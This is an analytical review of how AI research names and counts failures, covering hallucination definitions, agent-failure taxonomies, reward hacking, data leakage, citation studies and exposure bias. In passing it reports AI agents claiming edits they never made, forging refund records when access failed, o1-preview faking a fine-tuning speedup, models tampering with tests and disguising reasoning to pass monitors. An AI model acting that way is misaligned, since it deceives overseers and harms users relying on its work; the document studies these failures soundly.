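Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched 14 databases, including PubMed, Scopus and IEEE Xplore, for work published between January 2013 and October 2023. The searches returned 3,753 records, probably including duplicates because the databases overlap. The researchers screened the records by hand and kept 333 that gave a definition, original or taken from another paper, in connection with language models.

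They found no standard definition. Even within machine translation, one group wrote "fluent but inadequate" and another described the output as abnormal and unrelated to the source. They saw hardly any definitions outside computer science before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, yet papers about academia and health supplied 170 of the 333 definitions, compared with 19 for summarization and 4 for translation. The definitions from health are mostly about factual accuracy, while those from summarization and translation are more often about agreement with a source text. Most of the collection therefore reflects how people new to the word used it in the first year it was widely known.

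The coding was fairly loose. Koehn and Knowles never defined "hallucinated content", but the list credits them with defining it as fluent output unrelated to the input. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the summaries of each field's definitions, which may explain some of the similar wording across fields. Maleki and colleagues excluded "face hallucination", so the 333 definitions leave out the older, favourable sense from image research.

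They also listed proposed replacements for "hallucination". Østergaard and colleagues objected to the word in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, arguing that AI has no senses to deceive and that the metaphor stigmatizes people with mental illness. The proposed replacements include "confabulation", "delusion", "factual errors", "stochastic parroting" and "hasty generalizations", which are not synonyms. For example, "factual errors" describes a symptom, while "stochastic parroting", meaning the repetition of patterns from the training data without understanding, is a claim about the cause. Someone who tried to correct a jangle fallacy by treating the whole list as names for one thing would be committing the jingle fallacy.

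Venkit and colleagues (2024), in *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*, examined how 103 NLP papers characterize hallucination and surveyed 171 practitioners. They also found little agreement. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, report from this work that the share of papers defining the term has fallen steadily since 2021 and that about 40 percent of the people surveyed preferred "fabrication". Later audits make it hard to believe that the share fell because everyone now agrees on the meaning.

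A definition in an introduction may have little to do with what the researchers measured, so Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues (2025), in *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, looked at studies in which people judged outputs for hallucination. They screened 12,418 papers from NLP conferences and journals between 2019 and 2024, ranked the 731 that mentioned both hallucination and human evaluation, and read the top 150. That left 64 evaluations, about half of them on summarization.

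Most of these evaluations checked the output against the input. Only seven papers used outside knowledge, and for 11 it was unclear what the annotators had compared the output with. The health papers had nearly the opposite emphasis, probably because a doctor questioning a chatbot often supplies no source document. Under one definition, a score of zero meant "no stuff that is not factual", which leaves annotators to decide what to check. Twenty-seven papers reported no measure of agreement between annotators, so readers can't tell whether different people could apply the definitions consistently. Schmidtová and colleagues did not measure agreement in their own coding either, although two of them rechecked all of it.

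Kim and colleagues audited 91 text-related papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences from 2021 to 2025. Only 35 percent of the papers defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, and 23 percent distinguished detecting hallucinations from estimating a model's uncertainty. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 said the two should be kept separate, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work. The sample is small, but it suggests that researchers can know a word covers different things and still report a single number for it.

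They propose a test that separates wrong answers into types by asking the same question in different words:

- A *semantic illusion* is a confident wrong answer that some rewording, or another setting that adds no information, corrects.
- A *confabulation* is a confident wrong answer that none of these changes corrects.
- *Expressed uncertainty* is a case where no change produces the right answer but the model sometimes admits that it may not know. They do not count this as hallucination.

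They then re-evaluated 14 existing methods on two language models. Methods for correcting errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. This follows partly from the definitions, since a semantic illusion is an error that something simple can fix, so the detection result is more informative. Methods meant to detect hallucinations flagged expressed uncertainty more often than either kind of confident error, so a detector could get a good pooled score by flagging answers such as "I'm not sure". A drawback of the proposal is that it gives "confabulation" a second, narrower meaning. In Maleki and colleagues' list, the word meant any plausible but incorrect answer.

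### Names for 23 failures of AI agents

A search for one word will miss researchers who describe the failure without using it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the failures that occur when people delegate work to AI agents, such as an agent reporting that it edited a file it never touched. The researchers first sorted 120 Reddit posts into categories, then used a language model to look for missing categories in larger samples from a collection of 163,487 posts. They ended up with 23 categories of failure, each with a written definition.

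They then wanted to know how much research each failure had received. At first they counted papers, and processed more than 4,000 relevant ones, but they gave this up because they could not tell from a count whether the papers were scattered or came from a community with shared terms, benchmarks and workshops. To find the communities, they first had to learn what each one called the failure.

Claude Opus 5, working as an agent with access to the web and a database of papers, ran a separate search for each category:

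1. It proposed up to ten names, using only the written definition of the failure.
2. It searched for each name and kept it only if independent groups used it as the label of a topic, in a title, an abstract, a conference session or a call for papers. A name that one paper had coined and nobody had adopted was out.
3. It looked for names it had missed, by following the vocabulary of the papers it found and by checking what neighbouring fields called the same behavior. These included security, management, software engineering and *human factors*, the study of how people work with machines.
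4. It chose one of the surviving names as the main one. To conclude that no established name existed, it had to name at least two candidates and give reasons for rejecting them.

The searches kept 74 terms and discarded 233, about three-quarters of the candidates. For 15 of the 23 categories, the model's first guess at the main term was wrong. A researcher who searched only for the obvious name would therefore often use the wrong term, although a specialist might guess better than a language model given only a definition. The printed list of retained terms has about 120 entries instead of 74, presumably because the model added names it found in a later search for papers.

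The rule for keeping a term is a sensible way to avoid counting every newly coined name, but it also discards any name that one group gave a failure years ago and nobody else took up. Others are likely to rediscover this kind of early work.

For nine categories, the closest established name came from a field other than AI agent research. The table shows some matches between agent failures and terms from other fields.

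| What the agent does | Term in another field | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Departs from an approved plan | Conformance checking | Process mining, which analyzes records of how organizations work |
| Fails to adapt when circumstances change | Plan continuation error | Aviation |
| Acts outside its assigned role | Mode error | Aviation and human factors |
| Does work outside the task | Scope creep | Project management |
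| Starts needless sub-agents or gives them too much power | Confused deputy | Computer security |

Pilots make a *plan continuation error* when they carry on with a plan, such as landing at the intended airport, after worsening weather has made it unsafe. Mittal and colleagues illustrate the matching agent failure with an agent that processes refunds through a payment service. When the company changes its access keys, the agent's requests start to fail. The agent treats this as a glitch and edits refund records directly in the database, so they show refunds that nobody has paid.

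The pilot and the agent share a symptom in the broad sense that both misjudge a change in circumstances, but the pilot sticks to the old method while the agent replaces it with a worse one. The causes probably differ too. A pilot may press on because of fatigue or pressure to arrive on time, neither of which explains a language model's behavior. Aviation research could still help, for instance by suggesting ways to test whether a plan still makes sense, but someone would have to try it.

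The security example is a looser match. A *confused deputy* is a program with special permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into misusing them. In Norm Hardy's original example from 1988, a compiler had permission to write in a system directory that also held billing records. A user destroyed those records by giving their file name as the compiler's output file. The agent in the table hands out too much authority without anyone tricking it. Prompt injection, in which an outsider tricks the agent, looks much more like Hardy's example. Mittal and colleagues knew that some of the research concerned outside attackers, but kept it with a note to avoid understating the field.

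Several of the other retained terms, such as "human-in-the-loop" and "capability-based security", name remedies rather than failures, so the total does not measure how many synonyms each failure has. The search also missed some names. For agents that pass a check without doing what the check was meant to ensure, the list includes "reward hacking", "specification gaming", "reward tampering" and "Goodhart's law", but not "patch overfitting", even though the search was supposed to cover neighbouring fields including software engineering.

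The search found no established name for three of the categories. Separate papers on agents that keep running without making progress use "infinite agentic loop", "semantic livelock" and "agent loops". The failure is common. In a study of 73 experienced users, 11 of the 17 who rated it had encountered it.

The model next used the names to look for signs of an organized community, such as surveys, benchmarks, workshops and heavily cited papers. It found 214 such "artifacts". Only 20 concern agents acting for a user whose expectations are at stake, and another 146 concern language models in other settings. The remaining 48 are labeled "pre-LLM", which means only that they do not involve large language models, so even a new paper on process mining would get the label. These 48 show that related work exists elsewhere, but not that anyone rediscovered it.

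One author checked 98 of the artifacts without seeing the model's labels. The model had identified the cited work correctly in every case. The author considered only the topic, not causes, and judged that 83 artifacts fitted the failure category, 11 fitted partly and 4 did not fit. The sample was not random, and Mittal and colleagues report no comparable check of the names.

### Suitcase words and "reward hacking"

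A search by name works best when each name means one thing. Lipton and Steinhardt borrow Marvin Minsky's term *suitcase word* for a word that packs together several meanings. Minsky applied it to words like "attention" and "emotion", which cover mental processes that may not share "a single cause or origin". One of Lipton and Steinhardt's machine learning examples is "interpretability", which different papers use for unrelated methods and aims, so two papers can seem to belong to the same debate but be about different things. Another is "bias", which mixes legal, philosophical and statistical meanings.

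They accept some uses of suitcase words, such as "artificial intelligence" in the name of a university department. They object to an equation with a term for "intelligence" because it assumes that all the word's meanings can be measured on one scale. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) adds newer cases, including "unlearning" and "model collapse". Both papers give examples without counting them, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

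"Reward hacking" has also come to mean more than one thing. A forum post, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, distinguishes two meanings. In *misspecified-reward exploitation*, a model learns during training to earn a high reward in a way that its developers would have preferred not to reward. The boat that circled for points is an example. Nobody can identify this from behavior alone, because it depends on the reward used in training.

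In *task gaming*, a model cheats on a task given in its prompt. For example, METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a fine-tuning program run faster without changing what the program did. After several failures, o1-preview made the program simulate fine-tuning by copying an existing model and adding random noise to its weights.

The two often occur together, as when a coding model is rewarded in training for passing tests and learns to tamper with the tests. But each can occur without the other. A model may learn to flatter people or overuse the word "genuinely" because the system that scored its answers in training gave higher scores to answers that did so. It may learn to disguise its reasoning if training rewards reasoning that passes a monitor's checks. The model doesn't cheat on a task in its prompt in any of these cases.

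Training a model on documents about reward hacking can make it game tasks, and so can some training in which every label is correct. The post also mentions the more speculative possibility that well-designed rewards teach a model to be persistent, and that this persistence leads it to cheat when a task is too hard. If so, fixing the rewards would not remove all the cheating.

The name can also make a causal claim look better supported than it is. In a footnote quoted in the comments on the post, METR says it follows the common practice of calling any cheating "reward hacking", but notes that models receive no reward for their scores on its tests. METR takes the cheating as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training. The post's author replies that this is plausible but not the only explanation. METR's tests record what a model does, and deciding between the explanations would require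 evidence about the model's training.

The formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) fits the training sense because it concerns what happens to the true reward when a system optimizes an imperfect proxy for it. The paper uses "reward gaming" in its title but "reward hacking" in its abstract, so a title search for "reward hacking", the more common name, would miss one of the main papers on the subject.

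The distinction would be less clear for a model that wanted reward for its own sake, because it might treat training as another task to game. The post's author knew of no such model. For now, the distinction affects how to read Mittal and colleagues' count, which lists "reward hacking" as the main research term for one of their categories. Their example for that category is an agent that was supposed to debug a program but copied the real fix from the project's later history. Papers about badly designed training rewards may not explain this behavior, because it is task gaming.

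### Data leakage across the sciences

*Data leakage* occurs when information that a model would not have in real use gets into its training or evaluation and makes its test scores too high. A medical team might put scans of the same patient in both the training set and the test set. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews from 17 fields, including medicine, software engineering and computer security, whose researchers had found such errors. The errors affected 294 papers. By 2024, their online list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

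This tally counts affected papers. It cannot be used as an error rate because reviewers in different fields checked different samples for different mistakes. It will tend to rise as more people look for errors. The tally suggests that warnings in one science often failed to prevent the same mistakes in another, though it does not show which researchers had seen the warnings.

The common name, leakage, also covers several problems, and Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types. One is the overlap between training and test data in the example of the scans. Another is a predictor that reveals the answer, such as a prescription for blood-pressure drugs used to predict high blood pressure. Both inflate the test score, but separating the patients properly would fix only the overlap. In Kapoor and Narayanan's case study on predicting civil wars, complex models had seemed to do much better than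 logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better.

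## Measurements of who cites and works with whom

The tally of data leakage could not show whether researchers in one science had seen the warnings from another. Reference lists and co-author lists give some evidence about that, and several groups have now counted citations and co-authorships across large parts of AI research. These counts measure contact between communities but not whether the communities were studying the same failure, so they cannot establish a rediscovery on their own.

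### How often subfields cite one another

Raw citation counts are hard to interpret, because a large subfield would collect more citations than a small one even if authors picked their references blindly. *Propensity* corrects for size:

$$\text{propensity}(s \to t) = \frac{\text{citations from } s \text{ to } t}{\text{citations expected if } s \text{ chose targets at random}}.$$

Suppose a collection holds 40 NLP papers, 30 machine learning papers and 30 vision papers, and the NLP papers make 200 citations within it. If they cited at random, 80 of these citations would go to NLP papers and 60 to vision papers. If 160 go to NLP and 6 to vision instead, the propensities are 160/80 = 2 for NLP and 6/60 = 0.1 for vision.

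Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, calculated propensities for 32,559 papers published from 2015 to 2024 in eight NLP venues, four vision conferences and NeurIPS, which stands in for all of machine learning. They obtained reference lists for 21,633 of these papers, which contained 138,049 citations to other papers in the collection. The table gives the propensities for 2022 to 2024. Each percentage in brackets is the propensity multiplied by the cited subfield's share of the collection. The entry for NLP citing machine learning is an estimate from the rest of its row.

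| Citing papers | Citing NLP | Citing machine learning | Citing vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLP | 1.99 (82%) | 0.56 (16%) | 0.06 (2%) |
| Machine learning | 0.38 (16%) | 2.26 (65%) | 0.65 (19%) |
| Vision | 0.11 (5%) | 1.12 (32%) | 2.12 (64%) |

Papers in all three subfields cite their own subfield about twice as often as random choice would predict, and NLP and vision papers rarely cite each other. These ratios, called propensities, can be misleading for ranking the subfields. NLP has the lowest propensity to cite itself, but 82 percent of its citations go to other NLP papers, the highest such share of the three. Its propensity can't go much above 2.4 because NLP papers make up 41 percent of the collection. The limit for vision is about 3.3.

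Vision papers cite machine learning papers at 1.12 times the expected rate, so Muntakim and colleagues are wrong to write that citation between disciplines is "below chance for every pair". Their claim holds only for a second graph, where the same figure is 0.86. That graph links papers by the similarity of their text, in many cases starting from a sentence in one paper about a limitation or future work. It is a poor guide to renamed failures, because two groups that describe the same failure in different vocabularies will tend to write papers with dissimilar text.

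Even the real citations need careful interpretation. Random choice is a convenient baseline but not a scholarly ideal, since a paper on translation has better reasons to cite other translation papers than work on outlining objects in photographs. The data are also thin, with a median of four citations per paper after excluding everything outside the collection. A paper's venue is only a rough guide to its community. Rohrbach and colleagues' paper on invented objects in captions would count as NLP because EMNLP published it, although it draws heavily on vision research.

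### Whether the subfields are opening up

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* that all five subfields they studied have come to rely less on their own literature and more on other disciplines. The subfields are vision, NLP, machine learning, web and information retrieval, and general AI. The study covers 106,622 papers published at 13 conferences between 2000 and 2024.

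Li and colleagues also mapped the papers by the similarity of their text. In the map for 2000 to 2009, the subfields formed separate patches. By the map for 2020 to 2024, the patches had merged, and vision had joined NLP. The researchers attribute this to work that combines images and language. That is plausible, but some of the merging may come from crowding, because the later maps have many more points.

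This is compatible with Muntakim and colleagues' result, because one describes a trend and the other a level. A subfield whose propensity to cite itself fell from 3 to 2 would be more open than before but would still favor itself heavily. The category "other disciplines" is also broad. A vision researcher who cites more radiology is no more likely to come across a translation paper about hallucination.

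For NLP there does seem to be a real disagreement. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, traced about 3.1 million citations made by some 77,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research. The share going to other papers in the archive rose from 5 percent in 1980 to 20 percent in 2000 and 40 percent in 2020. To measure how widely the citations were spread over 23 fields, they used the index

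$$1 - \sum_f p_f^2,$$

where $p_f$ is the share of citations that go to field $f$. This is the probability that two citations picked at random belong to different fields. If 80 percent go to computer science and 20 percent to linguistics, the index is $1 - (0.64 + 0.04)$, or 0.32. For the works that NLP papers cite, it fell by 0.18 between 1980 and 2020, while the average over all fields rose by 0.08. The best-known figure from the study, a fall to 0.31 by 2022, concerns the papers that cite NLP.

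Some of the rise in NLP's self-citation, which Wahle and colleagues call growing insularity, comes from the field's growth. There was very little NLP to cite in 1980. The self-citation share grew eightfold between 1980 and 2020, but if NLP's share of all published research grew more than eightfold, NLP became less likely to cite itself relative to its size. By 2022, it cited itself about as much as the average field did.

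The index also treats computer science as a single field. An NLP paper that cites vision research on invented objects therefore adds to the computer science total and makes NLP look less diverse, even though this kind of contact could prevent a rediscovery. The study does document a loss of contact with older neighboring fields. Linguistics' share of NLP's citations outside computer science fell from 60.3 percent in 2000 to 26.9 percent in 2020. The software that assigned papers to fields was 86 percent accurate, which is enough to detect a change of that size.

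### Safety and ethics as separate camps

AI ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination and surveillance, and who should be held responsible for them. Their work overlaps with AI safety research on several topics, including how to explain a model's decisions, but researchers in the two fields often treat each other as rivals for money and attention.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and ethics researchers work together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then discarded papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Roytburg and Miller labelled papers with only safety keywords "pure" safety, those with only ethics keywords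 pure ethics, and the rest mixed. They labelled authors the same way, using the keywords in all their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp.

This figure is probably too high, because writing a paper together makes two people's labels more alike. Both authors receive the joint paper's keywords, and for someone with only two papers, that paper is half the evidence for their label. If the labels are applied strictly, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, since any keyword in it would make one of them mixed. Collaborations between the two sides must therefore involve mixed authors, who make up 51 percent of the network and whom the calculation presumably assigned to whichever side they lean toward.

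Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they shuffled the labels among the authors, and found that the real network was significantly more divided. But shuffling breaks the link between people's labels and their papers, so the comparison doesn't correct for collaborators getting similar labels from the papers they share. It would be fairer to label two collaborators using only the papers they wrote without each other.

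A paper's label also depends on the choice of keywords. "Interpretability" and "explainability" are on the safety list, while "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a paper on explaining loan refusals to applicants could be labeled safety or ethics depending on which word it uses. In a test on 225 papers, the safety keywords wrongly matched 41.3 percent of the papers they should have excluded, and the ethics keywords 56 percent. Roytburg and Miller therefore added the language model, whose decisions agreed with those of two human annotators more than 90 percent of the time. It removed irrelevant papers, but the labels of the remaining ones still came from keywords.

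Roytburg and Miller also looked at *bridge authors*, whose collaborations connect the two camps. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers, and 88.1 percent of these chains ran through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was 86.4 percent. So a few prolific authors connect the network as a whole, and this has little to do with the gap between safety and ethics. The abstract attributes more than 85 percent of the connections to 5 percent of papers, but the measurement in the paper is of authors.

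The better evidence for a gap is the number of steps between people. Chains of up to five co-authors connected 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled. Within safety, 23.6 percent of pairs were that close, but within ethics only 15.0 percent were. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to have a short chain to a random safety researcher than to a random colleague in ethics, so even this evidence doesn't quite show two closed camps.

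### What "disengaged" means

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classified 3,555 papers as ethics or safety by their source rather than by keywords. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the AIES and FAccT conferences. The 1,780 safety papers come from an earlier collection of published work and from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, so they include preprints, which Roytburg and Miller left out.

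A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field's positions and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Papers that scored below 3 on both counted as "disengaged" and made up 95.4 percent of the total. Of the other 163, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without much discussion, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field's approach.

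Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores can't detect a refusal, so the 95.4 percent is less dramatic than it sounds. A paper that proposes a faster way to find outliers in sensor data counts as disengaged even if it has no reason to mention ethics, and so does a paper that cites the other field in passing. The share of papers that never refer to the other field is more informative. It is 75 percent for ethics papers and 60 percent for safety papers.

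The model's scores are also somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the model was at first 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combination. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures do not reflect independent judgments. Only 100 of the papers they checked were randomly sampled from the disengaged group. If the model had misclassified 2 percent of the papers in that group, the three smaller groups would together be about 40 percent larger than reported, but the share of disengaged papers would fall only to about 93.5 percent. The general finding is therefore secure, but the comparison between 59 papers of one kind and 32 of another is unreliable.

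Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that separation can encourage reinvention, in which one field rediscovers the other's ideas without citing or learning from it. They describe this as a risk in the small group of papers that set the two fields side by side, but they don't count any cases. The warning seems to apply at least as well to papers that never mention the other field.

They do describe overlaps where a search for cases could begin. Ethics researchers study whether a system stays fair when the data change after training, and safety researchers study whether it keeps working. Researchers in both fields also complain that tests may not measure what they are supposed to. One ethics paper criticizes many benchmarks for never defining what they measure. A safety paper finds that a tool meant to detect whether a model takes a sentence to be true may be detecting whether the sentence contains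 a negation. NLP researchers had described a very similar failure years earlier, in classifiers that spotted contradictions in SNLI by looking for "no" and "not".

### Simultaneous discovery in physics and at ICLR

A July 2026 study of the ICLR conference finds very few simultaneous discoveries, which Merton called multiples, though we might expect many in AI if separation leads to duplicate work. The study's method comes from research on physics.

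Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, represent each paper $i$ by two lists of numbers, a past vector $p_i$ and a future vector $f_i$. A program takes random walks through the literature, stepping from each paper to one of its references. It then adjusts the vectors to predict which earlier papers $j$ a walk will reach soon after $i$:

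$$\Pr(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp(f_j \cdot p_i)}{\sum_k \exp(f_k \cdot p_i)}.$$

A paper's past vector reflects the work it built on, and its future vector reflects the later work that built on it. Two papers that later researchers use in the same way have similar future vectors, regardless of their titles.

For example, two teams announced the discovery of the same particle, the J/ψ meson, on the same day in November 1974, and the future vectors of their papers are closer to each other than to those of any other paper. Kim and colleagues searched the journals of the American Physical Society for other pairs of papers from the same year whose future vectors were nearest neighbors, and found 18,417. They then examined the 80 papers in these pairs that had more than 300 citations. Of these, 64 belonged to a simultaneous discovery, but 30 of the 64 came from authors who had split one finding across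 several papers. The other 34 reported findings that another team had made independently.

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied the method to 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025, counting only citations between ICLR submissions. Huang started with pairs of papers from the same year whose future vectors had a similarity of at least 0.9 out of 1, then filtered them in stages.

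| Requirement added | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Same year, similarity of at least 0.9 | 483,809 |
| No author in common | 482,850 |
| At least three ICLR citations each | 334 |
| Both papers in a recognized topic | 162 |
| Both papers in the same topic | 4 |

As a further check, Huang required that neither paper cite the other and that the two have enough readers in common:

$$\frac{|\text{citers}(A) \cap \text{citers}(B)|}{\min(|\text{citers}(A)|, |\text{citers}(B)|)} \ge 0.20.$$

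Of the 80 most similar pairs, 61 passed, but only 0.20 percent of the original 483,809 pairs did. Huang concludes that simultaneous discoveries are "an order of magnitude rarer in AI than in physics", probably because preprints let researchers see and cite parallel work before a conference deadline.

The comparison does not support that conclusion. The physics study did not estimate how common simultaneous discoveries are. Its 64 out of 80 is a success rate among famous papers, and the closest ICLR figure, 61 out of 80, is nearly as high. The physics study has no equivalent of the 0.20 percent, which mostly reflects how few citations the ICLR papers have. Two of the most similar pairs in the original pool matched papers on unrelated subjects, apparently because there was so little data on who cited them.

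The two studies also define independence in nearly opposite ways. Kim and colleagues counted a discovery as independent when a paper acknowledged its rival in the text or the references. Huang excluded any pair in which one paper cites the other. The two J/ψ papers, the best example in the physics study, cite each other, so Huang's ICLR study would have excluded them.

Even the surviving pairs are probably not discoveries of the same thing. The only same-topic pair among the top 80 is a paper on learning which lengths matter when a robot fits objects together and a benchmark for safe handling by robot hands. They share readers and a general subject, but their titles do not suggest a common finding.

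### Rediscoveries with separate readers

Huang's method could hardly detect the cases that matter most here. Suppose a captioning paper and a translation paper describe the same failure under different names, and 50 later papers cite each of them. If most readers stay in their own subfields and only three papers cite both, the overlap is 3/50, or 0.06, which is too low to pass the final check. The future vectors are slightly more likely to link the two papers, because they take in citations several steps away and might place the papers near each other if the literatures merged later. But the final check would still reject the pair until enough researchers cited both papers, and by then someone would already have noticed the connection.

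The study also restricts its search to a single year, which rules out delayed rediscoveries, such as the attacks on deep networks that Biggio and Roli say repeated work from several years before. It sorts papers into topics by their text, which tends to separate groups that use different words. And because it uses only ICLR's own citations, it can't detect an ICLR paper that repeated a finding from a speech conference. The study is reasonable evidence that few well-cited ICLR papers from the same year share a large part of their ICLR readership without citing each other, but its results would look much the same whether renamed rediscoveries were common or rare.

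The citation counts are more useful, but only as a guide to where to look for rediscoveries. When only 2 percent of the citations in NLP papers go to vision papers, an NLP researcher is less likely to find a vision paper on a given failure, and so more likely to describe the failure again from scratch. This reasoning applies on average, and the case histories show that individual papers can depart far from it. Gururangan and colleagues cited work on visual question answering, even though the gap between NLP and vision is the widest in the table, while Maynez and colleagues did not cite Cao and colleagues, who had published in the same subfield.

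A missing citation also has innocent explanations. The authors may have known the other work and considered it irrelevant, run out of space, or heard the idea in a talk without learning its source. In that last case they did draw on earlier work, so the result is not a rediscovery, even though the reference list looks the same. Citation data can only help show that the later authors did not use the earlier paper. Establishing a rediscovery also requires showing that the two papers describe the same failure in a stated sense and that one came first.

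No such data exist for several of the communities in the case histories. Neither Muntakim and colleagues nor Li and colleagues include Interspeech or ICASSP, the main speech conferences, so their data do not show how often speech researchers cite work on translation or captioning. Speech is one of the fastest-growing topics in Muntakim and colleagues' collection, but the only speech papers it includes are those sent to NLP or machine learning venues. The researchers who send papers there are presumably the ones most in touch with the other subfields.

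Both studies include reinforcement learning papers, which NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR publish, but count them as machine learning. A citation from a paper on reward hacking to one on image recognition at the same conference would therefore look like a citation within one subfield. Neither study covers software engineering or computer security, so both miss the links between program repair and AI safety and between spam filtering and vision. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that their collection may miss debates on web forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where safety researchers often discuss ideas.

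## Mathematical comparisons of failures with different names

A derivation can show whether two failures share a mathematical structure, which citation data cannot. But some structures are so general that sharing one is only weak evidence that two failures are the same.

### Errors that build on themselves

A system that learns to drive by copying a person's recorded driving trains only on situations that the person got into. If it drifts toward the edge of the road, it sees views missing from the recordings and becomes more likely to make another mistake. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total error can then grow with the square of the length of the task.

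Suppose the system makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is still on the expert's path, and that in the worst case it never recovers. A first mistake at step $t$ of a $T$-step task spoils that step and all the later ones, or $T - t + 1$ steps. The first mistake falls on any given step with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

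$$\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, this comes to 50.5. The exact figure is lower, 37.2, because a system can leave the path for the first time only once. The published bound, $T^2\varepsilon$, is looser and gives 100, which is the most mistakes possible in 100 steps anyway. If the system instead recovers immediately after each mistake, it makes $T\varepsilon = 1$ mistake on average.

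| Steps | Expected bad steps, immediate recovery | Expected bad steps, no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 |

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The system drives, the expert says what to do in each situation it gets into, and the system trains on all the answers so far. After enough rounds, the extra cost is roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can steer back within a step or two, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If one mistake sends the car off a bridge, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the guarantee is no better than before. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in situations the system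 itself gets into, which may be harder to learn, so DAgger will not always turn 37 bad steps into 1.

Ross and colleagues point out that Matti Kääriäinen had already found quadratic growth in 2006, for a system that predicts a sequence from its own previous outputs. The formula they quote fits a task where each slip switches the system between right and wrong. At the same error rate, it gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

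### The same structure in text

A language model usually learns to predict each word from the correct preceding words, a method called *teacher forcing*. In use, it continues from words it generated itself. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) described this mismatch, and a few months later *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) named it *exposure bias*.

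Bengio and colleagues proposed choosing at random, for each word during training, whether to feed the model the correct previous word or its own prediction, and using its predictions more often over time. Their speech recognition experiment shows how large the mismatch between training and use can be. The model labeled each short frame of audio based partly on its label for the previous frame.

| Previous labels in training | Frame error when given correct previous labels | Frame error when using its own |
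|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| Correct 25% of the time, falling to 0% | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| Always its own | 34.6% | 35.8% |

The two columns come from different sets of recordings, but that can hardly explain a gap of 31 points in one row and almost none in the others. The gain was smaller in image captioning. The CIDEr score rose from 89.5 to 92.1 when training mixed in the model's own words and to 90.9 when it mixed in random words, so about half of the gain did not depend on showing the model its own mistakes.

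*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows formally that teacher forcing is the same procedure as *behavior cloning*, the simple form of imitation learning that Ross and Bagnell analyzed. The text so far is the situation, the next word is the action, and the human writer is the expert being copied.

Arora and colleagues carried over the bounds less carefully. They write that the total error lies between $T\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$, but Ross and colleagues assume that the loss at a single step is at most 1. Arora and colleagues measure the loss at each step by the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, which has no upper limit, so the total error could exceed $T^2\varepsilon$ when the text is unfamiliar to the model. It can also fall below $T\varepsilon$ if the model produces text that is easier to predict than human writing. The quadratic bound does hold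 if $\varepsilon$ is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the writer give to any set of next words. The model then diverges from the writer at each step with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and the argument about the car applies as before.

None of this was a rediscovery as defined here, because both 2015 papers cite the earlier work. Ranzato and colleagues credit the idea of training on a model's own predictions first to Daumé and colleagues, who published SEARN in 2009, and then to Ross and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues mention DAgger only as a related idea, and a NeurIPS reviewer complained that they had "inappropriately dismissed" past methods. They replied that SEARN trains a new model in every round, which was impractical when one captioning model took about a week to train.

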